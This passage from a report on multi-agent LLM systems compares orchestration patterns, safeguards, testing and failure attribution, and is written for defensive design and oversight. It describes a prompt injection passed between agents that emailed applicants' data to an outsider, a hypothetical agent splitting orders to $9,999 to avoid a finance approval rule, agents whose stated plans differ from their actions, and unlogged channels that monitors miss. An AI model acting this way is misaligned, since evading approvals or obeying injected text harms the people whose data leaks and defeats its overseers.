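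Such a list matters more when one of the agents can do damage. Suppose a team has a Planner, a Writer, a Reviewer and an Executor that runs code. It takes ten turns, and the Planner goes first. A fixed rotation has one possible order. If a manager can pick anyone for each of the other nine turns, there are 4⁹ = 262,144 orders, or 3⁹ = 19,683 if nobody may speak twice in a row. Now suppose the developer allows only these moves:

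- from the Planner to the Writer;
- from the Writer to the Reviewer;
- from the Reviewer to the Writer or the Executor;
- from the Executor to the Writer or the Planner.

To count the orders that remain, let Pₙ, Wₙ, Rₙ and Eₙ be the number of allowed orders of n turns that end with each agent. The Writer can follow any of the other three, while each of the others can follow only one agent:

Wₙ₊₁ = Pₙ + Rₙ + Eₙ, Rₙ₊₁ = Wₙ, Eₙ₊₁ = Rₙ, Pₙ₊₁ = Eₙ

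The count starts with P₁ = 1 and the rest at zero.

| Turns | Ending with Planner | Writer | Reviewer | Executor | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 6 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 7 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| 8 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 9 |
| 9 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 13 |
| 10 | 2 | 8 | 5 | 4 | 19 |

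Only 19 orders remain. In all of them, the Executor acts only straight after the Reviewer, so the Writer can't slip in new code between the review and the execution. (In one of the 19, the Writer and the Reviewer alternate until the end and the Executor never acts.)

However, the list doesn't depend on what the Reviewer writes, so the manager can call the Executor even if the Reviewer has just rejected the code. *StateGate* (2026) points out more generally that a legal move through a graph doesn't prove that the agents completed the previous step. The developer could add a branch in code that checks the Reviewer's verdict, like the one in Conductor.

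Even then, the Reviewer may approve bad code. Replacing it with an ordinary program helps only partly, because programs also miss errors. In *Bounded Loops*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) deliberately damaged finished work to test whether the checks in their own published catalogue would detect the damage. They found 47 faulty checks. One was meant to catch invented legal citations, but it looked only for citations to law reports it was programmed to recognise, so it missed an invented case from a different one. After repairs, the checks caught all 209 damaged samples. When the researchers then tried new kinds of damage without changing the checks, 23.3% went undetected.

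A transition list takes little compute to run, but somebody has to decide whether to allow each ordered pair of agents. Four agents make 16 pairs, counting an agent followed by itself, and twenty make 400. The list also works only if every piece of code that picks a speaker enforces it. The bug report on AutoGen's rewrite described a fallback that bypassed a ban on repeated speakers, and a fallback could bypass a transition list in the same way.

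### State machines

In a transition list, the next move depends only on who spoke last. In a state machine, it can also depend on what happened. A state machine has a set of states, such as "solving" or "checking", and rules for moving between them. *StateFlow* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) applied this older idea from computer science to language models. Its rule is a function δ: S × Γ* → S, which takes the current state and the message history and returns the next state. The function can simply search for a word such as "Error", or it can query a model.

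One of their machines answers questions from a database. It always starts by listing the tables. In the next state, the model looks at what a table contains, then it writes a query. A successful query leads to a verification state, and a failed command leads to an error state. The run ends when the model submits an answer or reaches a limit on moves. Each state works much like a separate agent because it has its own instructions.

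The researchers compared this with ReAct, a method in which one model reasons, acts and decides for itself what to do next. They also rewrote ReAct's prompt to show a workflow similar to their own.

| | Solved, GPT-3.5 | Cost | Solved, GPT-4 | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 50.7% | $17.70 | 60.2% | $147 |
| ReAct with a similar workflow in its prompt | 57.7% | $18.10 | 57.9% | $141 |
| State machine | 63.7% | $3.82 | 69.3% | $36 |

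Showing the workflow in the prompt helped the weaker model and slightly hurt the stronger one, whereas putting it in code helped both. But the state machine also gave the model short instructions for each state, which may explain part of the gain. These instructions explain most of the saving, since even the longest was about a fifth the length of ReAct's prompt. The models are old, and newer ones would need less guidance.

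A state machine succeeded on 83.3% of simulated household chores, against 67.7% for a team of three AutoGen agents, and cost less than half as much. Many of its failures happened while it was looking for an object, and in some of these it kept revisiting the same places. The rules limited the moves between states but didn't stop the model from looping inside one.

The researchers also removed states from the database machine one at a time. Removing the state for looking at tables lowered success by nearly six points, but removing verification lowered it by only one and a half. A developer who removed states to save money would probably drop verification first, although it may be the step that matters most for safety.

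A state machine also takes more work to design than a prompt. The StateFlow paper acknowledges that people need a good understanding of the task to build one, so state machines are a poor fit for work that nobody has done before.

### Checking a graph before the run

The more rules a developer writes, the easier it is to make a mistake in them. *Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that reads the graph from a developer's code and looks for errors before any agent runs. It supports AutoGen and three other frameworks. To check whether agents can reach a risky tool without a person's approval, the program deletes the human steps from the graph, searches for a path from the start to the tool, and prints the path if it finds one.

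This search covers every path, including paths no test has tried. The program's basic checks take about a tenth of a second even for a graph with 5,000 steps. Of 18 sample workflows, five had structural defects. In one, an agent drafted replies to ordinary emails but had no connection to the step that sent them. Ten workflows had no human step, though some of these arguably didn't need one. The researchers wrote the samples themselves and included defects on purpose, so the figures don't show how common such mistakes are in practice.

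A program like this can correctly check a rule that doesn't capture the intended safeguard. The search for a risky route checks only whether a person appears somewhere before the tool. It would pass a graph in which a person approves some code, the Executor runs it, and another agent then revises the code and sends it straight back to the Executor. One of the paper's sample rules, "Deploy approval", requires an approval to follow each deployment, so a system could deploy before asking for approval without breaking the rule. In one framework, the program identifies human steps by the word "human" in their names, so an agent called "humanizer", which makes text sound more natural, would presumably count as a person.

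The program doesn't judge what the models write, and if the graph changes during the run, someone has to check it again.

A model can also write the graph, as long as code checks it before the agents start. *DynAMO* (Kushwaha, Vardhan and colleagues, 2026) does this for industrial maintenance requests, such as investigating a cooling unit's vibration. A model plans the tasks, and code confirms that every agent exists, every task depends only on earlier ones, and there are no loops. If the plan fails these checks, the model gets the reason and tries again, up to five times. The pattern is therefore flexible during planning and fixed afterwards.

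The researchers scored 11 workflows by hand. The agents ran in the right order in nine and completed the task in eight. The test was very small and did not compare the system with a rival, but it shows that a plan can pass the checks and still be wrong. The way the program handles bad plans is also a bit worrying. It rejects loops, but it can also delete a dependency that refers to a nonexistent task. If the model has mistyped the name of an inspection, the repair could then start before the inspection is finished, so rejecting the plan would be safer.

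### Blocking calls during the run

A graph limits the agents only if something enforces it. *AgentGuardian* (2026) describes a system that builds a graph of the tool sequences in records of an agent's earlier runs and forbids any other sequence. An agent that normally looks up an invoice and then emails the customer couldn't delete the invoice. The graph alone wouldn't stop it from emailing the invoice to the wrong person, so the system also restricts the inputs each tool accepts.

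Learning the rules from records saves the developer from writing them. But the records may not include rare legitimate sequences, and any bad habits in them become part of the rules.

The best measurements of enforcement come from *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026), which tests a defence against prompt injection called CaMeL. In CaMeL, one model writes an agent's steps as a program before it sees any outside text, and a second model, which has no tools, reads that text. Hostile text can influence which of the planned branches the agent takes, but it can't add a new step. On the paper's benchmark for teams of agents, prompt injection succeeded in 12.9% of cases without this defence and 0.2% when each agent had it.

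The problem is larger than the remaining 0.2% suggests, because limiting each agent separately doesn't limit what the team can do. In one demonstration, a team of three agents leaked data even though each agent had the defence and kept to its own program. A user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to a colleague on Slack. A hostile instruction in the database ended up in the summary, which the orchestrator passed to a notification agent. That agent treated everything it received as its user's request, so it planned an extra step and emailed the applicants' data to an outsider.

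Peters-Gill and colleagues closed this gap by sending instructions and untrusted data through separate channels, and attacks succeeded 0.0% of the time. The agents completed fewer tasks, though the drop was modest for the strongest models. If that trend continues, strict enforcement will reduce task completion less as models improve.

Code can also check what agents pass to each other. *Maat* presents a checker that compares each handoff with a fixed record, such as a list of approved suppliers or the limits in a contract. It uses no language model, so it always gives the same verdict on the same input. But its developers keep the internal rules secret, so outsiders can't fully inspect them.

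*guardscope* (2026) counts 15 routes by which a model's decision can turn into an action, and each of these controls can block only actions on the routes that pass through it. A control could therefore miss something like the message board that OpenAI's agents improvised.

### Caps on rounds and retries

A cap ensures that the run ends if each step also has a time limit. Different caps stop different kinds of waste, which is why Agent Framework's magentic pattern has separate caps for rounds, stalls and restarts.

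Caps can easily interact in ways the developer didn't intend. Suppose that each of two agents may send finished work back to the other three times, and that a restart also resets the other agent's count. They can then restart each other for ever, and neither ever uses up its allowance. Bhardwaj and colleagues show that one shared allowance for the whole run prevents this. If R is that allowance and mᵥ is the number of attempts that step v may make before each restart, the worst case is

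(R + 1) × Σmᵥ

attempts in total. With four steps, three attempts each and two restarts, that is 3 × 12 = 36. The developer knows this figure before the run and can work out the largest possible bill.

A cap may end a run before the task is finished, and caps do reduce success. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) reports that, in simulated customer service, capping a single agent at a level that three quarters of its runs had stayed within lowered its success by 4.0 points on telecom tasks and 6.7 on airline tasks. Teams had more trouble with their budgets. Across ten combinations of model and industry, 391 of 1,500 team runs (26%) failed because the budget ran out, including 72 of 150 runs for one model on retail tasks.

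A low cap on retries may do little harm. *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (2026) sets the default at three, because other research found that models get much worse at fixing code after two or three attempts. A person should then take over. Stopping a run early can leave a task half done, for example when the new booking has been made but the old one hasn't been cancelled. Bhardwaj and colleagues therefore reserve part of the budget so that a run that hits its limit can still write notes for whoever continues the work.

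### Approval by a person

AutoGen lets a developer choose how often a person takes part. Wu and colleagues describe an "ALWAYS" setting, in which the user proxy asks the person for input on every turn. If the person skips a turn, the proxy normally runs the assistant's code, so someone who presses enter without reading the code has approved it.

*Governed Reasoning for Institutional AI* (2026) takes a stricter approach. Its program has separate states for a review that is waiting, approved, rejected or timed out. A step that needs approval can't run until someone with the right authority approves it, and an attempt to skip a state causes an error. The drawback is that an absent reviewer delays the work.

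A person can approve the order of the agents, the plan or a single action:

- In AG2, a person can pick every speaker. This gives complete control over the order, but the person has to follow the whole conversation, and a chosen agent can still misuse its tools.
- *MarkovSim* (2026) describes agents that set up engineering simulations. An engineer has to approve the description of the problem and then the plan before the work starts. One review can catch a misunderstanding early, but it covers only what the agents intend to do, and they may depart from the plan, as Magentic-One's can.
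- In Microsoft's Agent Framework, a developer can mark a tool as needing approval. The run pauses whenever an agent tries to use it, no matter which agent asks or how the team got there.

Tool approval is the best choice for actions that are hard to undo, because it works even when no one predicted the route the agents would take. The reviewer must see enough to judge the request, though. A request that says only "Send email?" is easy to approve by mistake, while the full text and the address give the reviewer something to check. If reviewers get forty requests a day, most will probably stop reading them, so it helps to require approval for only a few tools.

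*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) classifies an approval as predictable when the approver picks from set options, but as about as unpredictable as a model's output when the approver answers in free text. A reply such as "Fine, but leave out the second table" is useful to the team, but a model has to interpret it, so the revised email should go back for another approval.

### Do limits remove the benefit of flexibility?

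The case against limits is that developers choose a flexible pattern because they can't foresee the work, so they also can't foresee which moves it will need. Under the rules for the Planner, Writer, Reviewer and Executor, for example, a Reviewer that finds the plan is wrong can't return the work to the Planner, because only the Executor can do that. The team would have to run code based on a bad plan before changing it.

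But most of those rules aren't necessary for safety. If the aim is to have a review before every execution, one rule is enough: the Executor may act only straight after the Reviewer. Every order can then continue with the Planner, the Writer or the Reviewer, and an order that ends with the Reviewer can also continue with the Executor. Since any order of n − 1 turns can be followed by the Reviewer, the total for n turns follows

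Tₙ₊₁ = 3Tₙ + Tₙ₋₁

with T₁ = 1 and T₂ = 3. For ten turns, this gives 42,837 orders instead of 19, and the Reviewer can now go back to the Planner. The longer list makes the run easier to predict, but it adds nothing to this particular guarantee.

A developer can also limit the order of agents and their roles separately. Dochkina's most successful protocol, for example, fixed the order but not the roles. A team could instead work in any order while code restricts each role. *TRiSM for Agentic AI* (2025) suggests this kind of restriction for a coding agent, which can compile programs but can't read customer data.

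The evidence that limits can improve results comes mostly from tasks with a known structure, such as querying a database. We can infer little from it about open-ended research, where a model's freedom to change course should help most. There, it makes more sense to restrict the tools agents can use than the order in which they work. A team of research agents that needs approval for every outgoing email can still search, replan and consult one another freely.

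## Predicting, monitoring and tracing a run

Code can block only the actions that a developer thought to forbid, so someone still has to test a multi-agent system before release, watch it while it runs and investigate its failures. *CatchBench* (2026) similarly divides failure detection into an audit before the run, live prediction that keeps false alarms within a set limit, and diagnosis afterwards. An interaction pattern that makes one of these tasks easier can make another harder.

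### How many test runs are enough?

If a fixed sequence includes a compulsory review, a developer can tell from the code that the review will happen, without running a test. If a manager model decides when to call the reviewer, the developer has to run the system many times and count how often the review happens.

Say the manager skips the reviewer in a share p of runs, and one run doesn't affect the next. The chance of seeing no skips in n runs is then (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that p is below 1 in 1,000, the developer needs a streak of clean runs so long that a system with p = 0.001 would produce it at most 5% of the time:

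0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995

Statisticians often use 3/p as a shortcut, which gives 3,000 runs. If one skip turns up, the same claim needs about 4,740 runs. At $3 and 20 minutes per run, in line with Magentic-One's figures in 2024, 3,000 runs would cost $9,000 and take 1,000 hours of running time, although many could run at once.

The result also applies only to requests like those in the test. Suppose 1 in 100 requests to the lesson-planning team involves an outdoor activity, and the manager skips the reviewer in 5% of those and never otherwise. The overall skip rate is 1 in 2,000, which meets the target, even though 1 in 20 outdoor lessons, where children could get hurt, goes unreviewed. To show that the limit holds for outdoor lessons, the developer would need to test 3,000 outdoor requests. Testing ten such categories would take 30,000 runs. Even then, the developer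 would know little about how the system handles an attacker, who looks for the unusual request that causes a skip.

A flexible system also spreads its test runs over many routes. If the manager takes a particular route in 0.5% of runs, 3,000 test runs will include it about 15 times. If all 15 are harmless, they support only the claim that this route causes harm less than 18% of the time. In a fixed sequence, all 3,000 runs test the same route.

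Fixed patterns still need testing, because reading the code doesn't show whether the reviewer notices a dangerous plan. But the developer can focus all the testing on that question, because the code guarantees that the review happens. A rule in code that forces the review has the same benefit in a group chat, which is a good reason to add the rule even if the manager has never skipped a review.

### The same task twice

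A single test of each task isn't enough, because the same system can behave differently on the same request. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, advise developers to repeat each simulation from the same starting point and count how often it fails. They also suggest rewording the agents' prompts without changing the meaning, to see whether the team's behaviour changes. In AutoGen's 12-task pilot, the wording of the selection prompt seemed to matter, though the sample was tiny.

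The route a run takes varies more in a group chat than in a fixed pipeline, as the predictability scores of the six-agent system showed. But a pipeline that always takes the same route can still give a different answer each time, because models generate the content of every step.

An average success rate hides this second kind of variation. A team that solves 70% of 100 tasks might solve the same 70 in every run, or it might have a 70% chance of solving each task in each run. In the second case, it would solve a given task three times in a row only 34% of the time (0.7³). The first team is much better for a company that wants to automate a routine job, because the company can learn which tasks not to give it. To tell the two apart, a developer has to run each task several times and report how many tasks the team solved every time.

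Repeated runs also help show which differences between patterns are real. Without them, the small advantage of learned pruning over random pruning might have looked more convincing.

Two runs may consult the same experts in a different order and be equally safe. It therefore makes more sense to track a few specific events, such as whether a review took place, which tools the agents used and why the run ended, than to track every difference in route.

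### The Gradient Institute's staged method

Reid and colleagues wrote their guide for the Gradient Institute, with support from the Australian government. It covers "governed" systems, in which one organisation controls how all the agents are set up and deployed. Its premise is that "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents". The team that leaked job applicants' data is a good example.

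The method has four stages, each of which exposes the organisation to a little more harm:

1. In a simulation, the real agents work in a virtual environment. Testers can interrupt messages, break a tool, add a malfunctioning agent or change the number of agents.
2. In a sandbox, the conditions are realistic but the system is completely isolated.
3. In a pilot, the system does real work on a small scale, with extra controls and closer human oversight.
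4. In full deployment, staff monitor the known failures and have ways to discover new ones, such as feedback from users.

Each stage tests the conclusions of the one before, and if the two disagree, the organisation should find out why before it continues. The guide calls this building up validity, meaning evidence that a test measures what matters and predicts what will happen in real use. It also warns against measuring coordination by counting messages that express agreement. The agent in Huang's study that accepted a false claim of a bug fix would have scored well on that measure.

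A short simulation may end before the agents start to adapt to each other, and a simulation with few tools hides an agent's tendency to choose the wrong one. In pilots, close human oversight can hide coordination problems that appear once people step back. AutoGen advises removing the human after success on a small scale, but that success may have depended on the human.

To allow for such gaps, Reid and colleagues suggest multiplying the failure rate in simulation by a safety factor. If 2 in 1,000 simulated runs fail and the factor is 5, the organisation should expect about 1% of real runs to fail. They recommend smaller factors for well-tested simulations of constrained environments and larger ones for complex settings, so a flexible pattern would usually need a larger factor. The choice is a matter of judgment, however, and two careful analysts could easily choose values that differ tenfold.

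The formula also gives a failure rate of zero whenever no simulated run fails, whatever the factor. It would be safer to apply the factor to the highest failure rate that the test can't rule out. After 3,000 runs without a failure, that rate is about 0.1%, so a factor of 5 gives about 0.5%.

For rare failures, the guide recommends stress tests rather than more runs under normal conditions. In the eclipse lesson, whether the draft got a review depended on its last line. A tester could write a hundred drafts with different endings and probably find the weakness in an afternoon. That wouldn't show how often the failure happens in ordinary use, so runs under normal conditions are still useful.

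The guide also treats an agent with a new prompt or an additional tool as effectively a different agent, which would mean repeating at least some of the tests after every such change.

### What a monitor can see

A monitor (a person, a program or another model) can watch a running system for problems. The interaction pattern affects where the messages are and how much information the monitor has about what should happen next.

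| Pattern | Where to find the messages | What the monitor knows in advance | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed sequence | At each handover | The next agent and the kind of output to expect | An agent may do a lot within one step |
| Parallel agents | In several places at once | Which agents are running | Events overlap |
| Group chat | In one shared thread | The members and any banned moves | The thread gets long, and the manager's reasons may be missing |
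| Handoffs | In each agent's context | Which transfers the developer allowed | Nobody sees the whole run unless the program collects the messages |
| Orchestrator with ledgers | In the instructions, replies and ledgers | The current plan, which may change | The agents may depart from the plan |
| Agents that organise themselves | Anywhere that one agent can write and another can read | Very little | Some channels may be unknown |

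A fixed order makes one kind of monitoring very simple. If the writer should follow the researcher but doesn't, the system has a fault that a few lines of code can detect. In a group chat, an unfamiliar order might be a mistake or a sensible response to new information, so the monitor has to evaluate the content and will sometimes be wrong.

Even a good monitor can produce mostly false alarms. If a company has 10,000 runs a day and 10 go seriously wrong, a monitor that catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest will raise about 109 alerts, only 9 of them real. If the staff have time to review only 20 alerts a day, they must raise the threshold for an alert, and the monitor will miss more of the serious cases.

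### Messages that never reach the answer

Many companies check what a system sends to the user, but that check can't detect a problem that stays between the agents. Consider a clinic where one agent reads patients' records and another books appointments. When a patient asks for a follow-up visit, the first agent forwards the full record, including a psychiatric diagnosis, although the booking agent needs only a name and a preferred day. The patient receives the message "Tuesday at 10:00", which shows no sign of a problem. But the diagnosis has reached an agent that had no use for it, and if that agent includes it in notes it writes to an outside calendar service, it has also left the clinic.

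In a fixed sequence, the developer can limit the handover to two fields, and code can reject anything else. An orchestrator that writes its own instructions may include different details each time, so somebody has to check the actual messages. A group chat is the easiest pattern to monitor because all the messages are in one thread, but it can also leak the most inside the team because every agent in the chat receives the diagnosis.

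A monitor that reads every message can still miss some problems if it judges each message separately. Reid and colleagues describe a hypothetical shop where one agent tries to keep products in stock and another tries to save cash. The second agent introduces a rule that any order above $10,000 needs the finance chief's approval. The first responds by splitting large orders into purchases of $9,999. Each purchase is within the rules, so a monitor can tell that the agent is avoiding approval only by looking at the daily total.

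Agents' explanations are less reliable evidence than their actions. According to the guide, a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its output, and an agent sometimes says it will do one thing and does another. A monitor should therefore compare what an agent said it would do with the record of its tool calls.

### Volume and parallel work

People usually judge such records more reliably than machines do, but human review is slow and expensive. Rules in code are fast but find only what someone anticipated. A language model can read everything, but Reid and colleagues warn that it may invent details or defer to confident wording. They advise testing it separately for each multi-agent system, against a sample that people have labelled. The model that read traces for METR after the attack on Hugging Face made mistakes that show why this testing is necessary.

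When agents send too many messages to read, simple counts help. A sudden rise in exchanges between two agents may mean they are stuck. A monitor could also read every message that leads up to a risky action and only a sample of the rest.

Agents working in parallel can also make mistakes that don't show in any single agent's log. For example, two purchasing agents might both read that $5,000 remains in the budget, and each might then spend $4,000. The overspending is visible only to someone who compares the two logs. Even a log in time order may mislead, because an agent may read a message some time after it was sent. Fixed patterns have these problems too, so a parallel stage with a fixed set of agents can be harder to follow than a group chat in which only one agent speaks at a time.

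### Who caused the failure, and when?

An ordinary program often stops with an error message where it fails, but an agent can fail silently, as *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) notes, and go on to produce a wrong or unsafe result. Someone then has to work backwards through the trace. Failure attribution is the attempt to identify the agent and step responsible.

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, turned this into a test for language models. Their target is the "decisive error", the mistake whose correction would have turned failure into success. Let Z(τ) be 1 if a run τ failed and 0 if it succeeded, and let τ′ be the same run after someone corrects agent i's mistake at step t. The earlier steps stay the same and the later ones adjust. The mistake is decisive if

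Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ′) = 0

If several mistakes qualify, the earliest one is the decisive error. In the council's bus plan, the decisive error occurs when the counting agent uses a weekly figure as a daily one. The scheduling agent requests too many buses because of that error.

Blame is harder to assign if a reviewer was supposed to check the figure and didn't. Under Zhang's rule, the counting agent is still responsible. Under the rule in *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the reviewer is responsible, because the run was recoverable until the reviewer missed the mistake. Both answers are reasonable. The first shows which work to improve and the second shows which safeguard failed, so a safety team may care more about the second. But a method that scores well under one rule could score badly under the other.

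Experts also find the task difficult. Three of them spent about 84 hours, or 27 minutes per run, labelling the 184 failed runs in Zhang's dataset, Who&When. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their own labels. In Chen's dataset, the experts' first independent labels agreed at 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. They settled the uncertain cases by discussion.

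### From 14% to about 50%

Who&When contains 126 failures of generated teams and 58 of Magentic-One, a team designed by hand. CaptainAgent, a program in AG2's software library, built each generated team to suit one question. In the main tests, GPT-4o either read the whole log at once, read one step at a time and stopped at the first mistake, or repeatedly split the log in half and chose the half that seemed to contain the mistake.

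The paper reports a best accuracy of 53.5% for naming the agent, achieved by reading the whole log, and 14.2% for naming the step, achieved by reading the log step by step. On the generated teams, reading the whole log found the right step about 13% of the time, less often than the 19% expected from random guessing.

Later methods try to separate the original mistake from its consequences. In *DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a model lists suspicious steps, draws a graph of which steps depend on which, and picks a suspect. The program then estimates how much the result would improve if each step connected to the suspect were correct. EMFA, described in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026), traces the final mistake backwards and also looks for loops in which agents keep repeating themselves. It selects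 up to four suspects and asks a model whether correcting each one would have made the run succeed.

*BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) examines how each agent used what it received. In the paper's example, a program correctly finds that Braintree and Honolulu are the presidential birthplaces farthest apart. The next agent misreads this as Honolulu and Quincy, which becomes the final answer. Tracing the answer only to its source would lead to the program, even though the program was right.

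The table shows accuracy in percent. Zhang's row gives the best of the three methods in each column.

| | Correct answer available | Generated teams: agent | Generated teams: step | Magentic-One: agent | Magentic-One: step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, 2025 | No | 51.1 | 16.6 | 53.4 | 8.8 |
| DCFA, average of six models | Yes | – | 44.8 | – | 20.7 |
| EMFA | No | 66.7 | 50.0 | 74.1 | 32.8 |
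| BLADE | No | 66.7 | 54.0 | 58.6 | 31.0 |
| Chen and colleagues, other logs | No | 58.8 | 24.7 | 61.5 | 26.4 |

DCFA's figures aren't directly comparable with the others because it uses the correct answer to the original question, which people investigating real failures often don't have. The Magentic-One results rest on only 58 failures, so EMFA's 3.45-point lead over the previous best method amounts to two logs. When Liao and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with three other models, EMFA found the right step in only 25% to 29% of the Magentic-One failures and about 40% of the others, so part of its success may be specific to GPT-4o, an old model.

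Progress since 2025 has been fast, but the best of these methods still names the wrong step about half the time on generated teams and two thirds of the time on Magentic-One. *DeFA* (2026) reports that a basic step-by-step method finds the exact step in 22% to 27% of cases but comes within three steps in about 60%. However, most of these logs are so short that this range can cover most of the run. On Magentic-One's longer logs alone, the best of Zhang's three methods came within three steps only 30% of the time.

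The methods are more useful for finding patterns across many failures than for diagnosing a single one. All three of Zhang's methods correctly identified WebSurfer as the agent in Magentic-One that made the largest number of decisive errors, although they were often wrong about individual runs. A developer could use this result to decide which agent to improve first. After a serious accident, a person should still read the trace. Cost is unlikely to stop developers from using automated analysis as well, since Guo and colleagues estimate that BLADE analysed 1,228 failures for about $1.90.

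### Hand-built and generated teams

Methods for tracing failures score higher on generated teams than on hand-built ones, but this may be because the generated teams' logs are shorter. EMFA found the right step in 50% of the failures of generated teams and 33% of those of Magentic-One, which is hand-built, and DCFA shows a similar gap. The generated teams' logs average 8.7 steps and Magentic-One's average 51.6, so a random guess is right 19% of the time for the generated teams and only 4% for Magentic-One. Relative to chance, EMFA did better on Magentic-One. Zhang and colleagues also found that the accuracy of all their methods dropped to nearly zero on the longest logs.

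There is no consistent difference in naming the agent. EMFA did better on the hand-built system, and BLADE did better on the generated teams. Chen and colleagues reran both kinds of system and recorded much fuller traces. Their method then found the right step about equally often in both, in roughly a quarter of cases, or 31% when it also had the correct answer.

This comparison provides little evidence about how fixed and flexible patterns differ, because both systems are flexible. People wrote Magentic-One's roles by hand, but a model directs the work during the run.

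### What a trace has to contain

A log that records only what the agents wrote omits what each agent received. To explain a wrong answer, an investigator has to know whether the agent received wrong information or misread correct information. Chen and colleagues judged that at least 21% of the failures in Who&When are impossible to attribute reliably for this reason.

They measured the effect on their own traces. With all the information available, their method found the right agent 66% of the time and the right step 30% of the time. Without the agents' inputs, accuracy fell to 56% and 19%. When they also removed the description of the team, its prompts and its design, accuracy fell to 54% and 17%. Better records improved step accuracy by more than EMFA's latest improvement over rival methods, and any developer can already keep such records.

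The recording tool sits between the agents and the language model and stores every request and reply, so developers don't have to rewrite the agents. It works with CaptainAgent's teams and Magentic-One, which are built with AG2 and AutoGen. The record also contains every private detail the agents exchanged, so the clinic would have to protect its logs as carefully as its patient records.

Chen and colleagues also let their method restart a run from a suspicious step with a correction. This raised step accuracy from 30.3% to 33.3%, a modest gain for the extra work. Restarts are harder to interpret in a flexible system, because a corrected run may succeed either because the correction helped or because the manager happened to choose a better route. The investigator should restart the run several times with the correction and several times without it, then compare the success rates.

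### Can anyone oversee a flexible system?

Nobody can list all the routes of a flexible system in advance, test them all or be sure which agent will act next. But oversight also includes reading what happened in a run, which can be easier with a flexible system than with a fixed one.

Suppose the council's three bus-planning agents form a fixed pipeline, but each runs in a different department, with its own log and access rules. An auditor who questions the number of buses has to request three logs, match their timestamps and work out which version of the passenger figures the scheduling agent received. If the same agents worked in a group chat, the auditor could read a single thread. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* argues more generally that the structure of a team affects which failures people can observe and attribute.

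Guo and colleagues' results give this reply some support. They tested BLADE on failures from Who&When Pro. According to *ReCast* (2026), the dataset's makers planted an error in a successful run and kept the run only if it then failed. Magentic-One, which has a central orchestrator, was the easiest system to trace, even though a model directed it. BLADE found the planted step in 80.9% of its runs, compared with 65.4% for the MetaGPT pipeline and 56.6% for a system in which agents debate.

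But the three systems may have differed in many other ways, including the tasks and the length of the runs, so the orchestrator may not be the cause of the gap. Planted errors are also much easier to find than natural ones. BLADE found only 31.0% of the decisive steps in Magentic-One's natural failures.

The same experiment shows how a central record can help investigators. Magentic-One's progress ledger keeps a copy of each instruction that the Orchestrator gives. In 636 of 811 runs, the planted error was the only message that differed from its copy, so Guo and colleagues removed the copies to avoid giving the answer away. Outside an experiment, the copies could reveal that somebody had altered a message. They wouldn't expose the Orchestrator's own mistakes, which would appear in both the message and its copy.

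The reply doesn't apply to every flexible pattern. With handoffs, the record may be as scattered as in the council's pipeline, and agents that organise themselves may use channels that no log includes. A fixed pipeline can also have a central thread, because that depends on how the developer shares and stores messages. The council could keep the fixed order and send all three agents' messages through one recorder. For a job with known steps, the auditor would then have a single log and a list of the steps that should appear in it.
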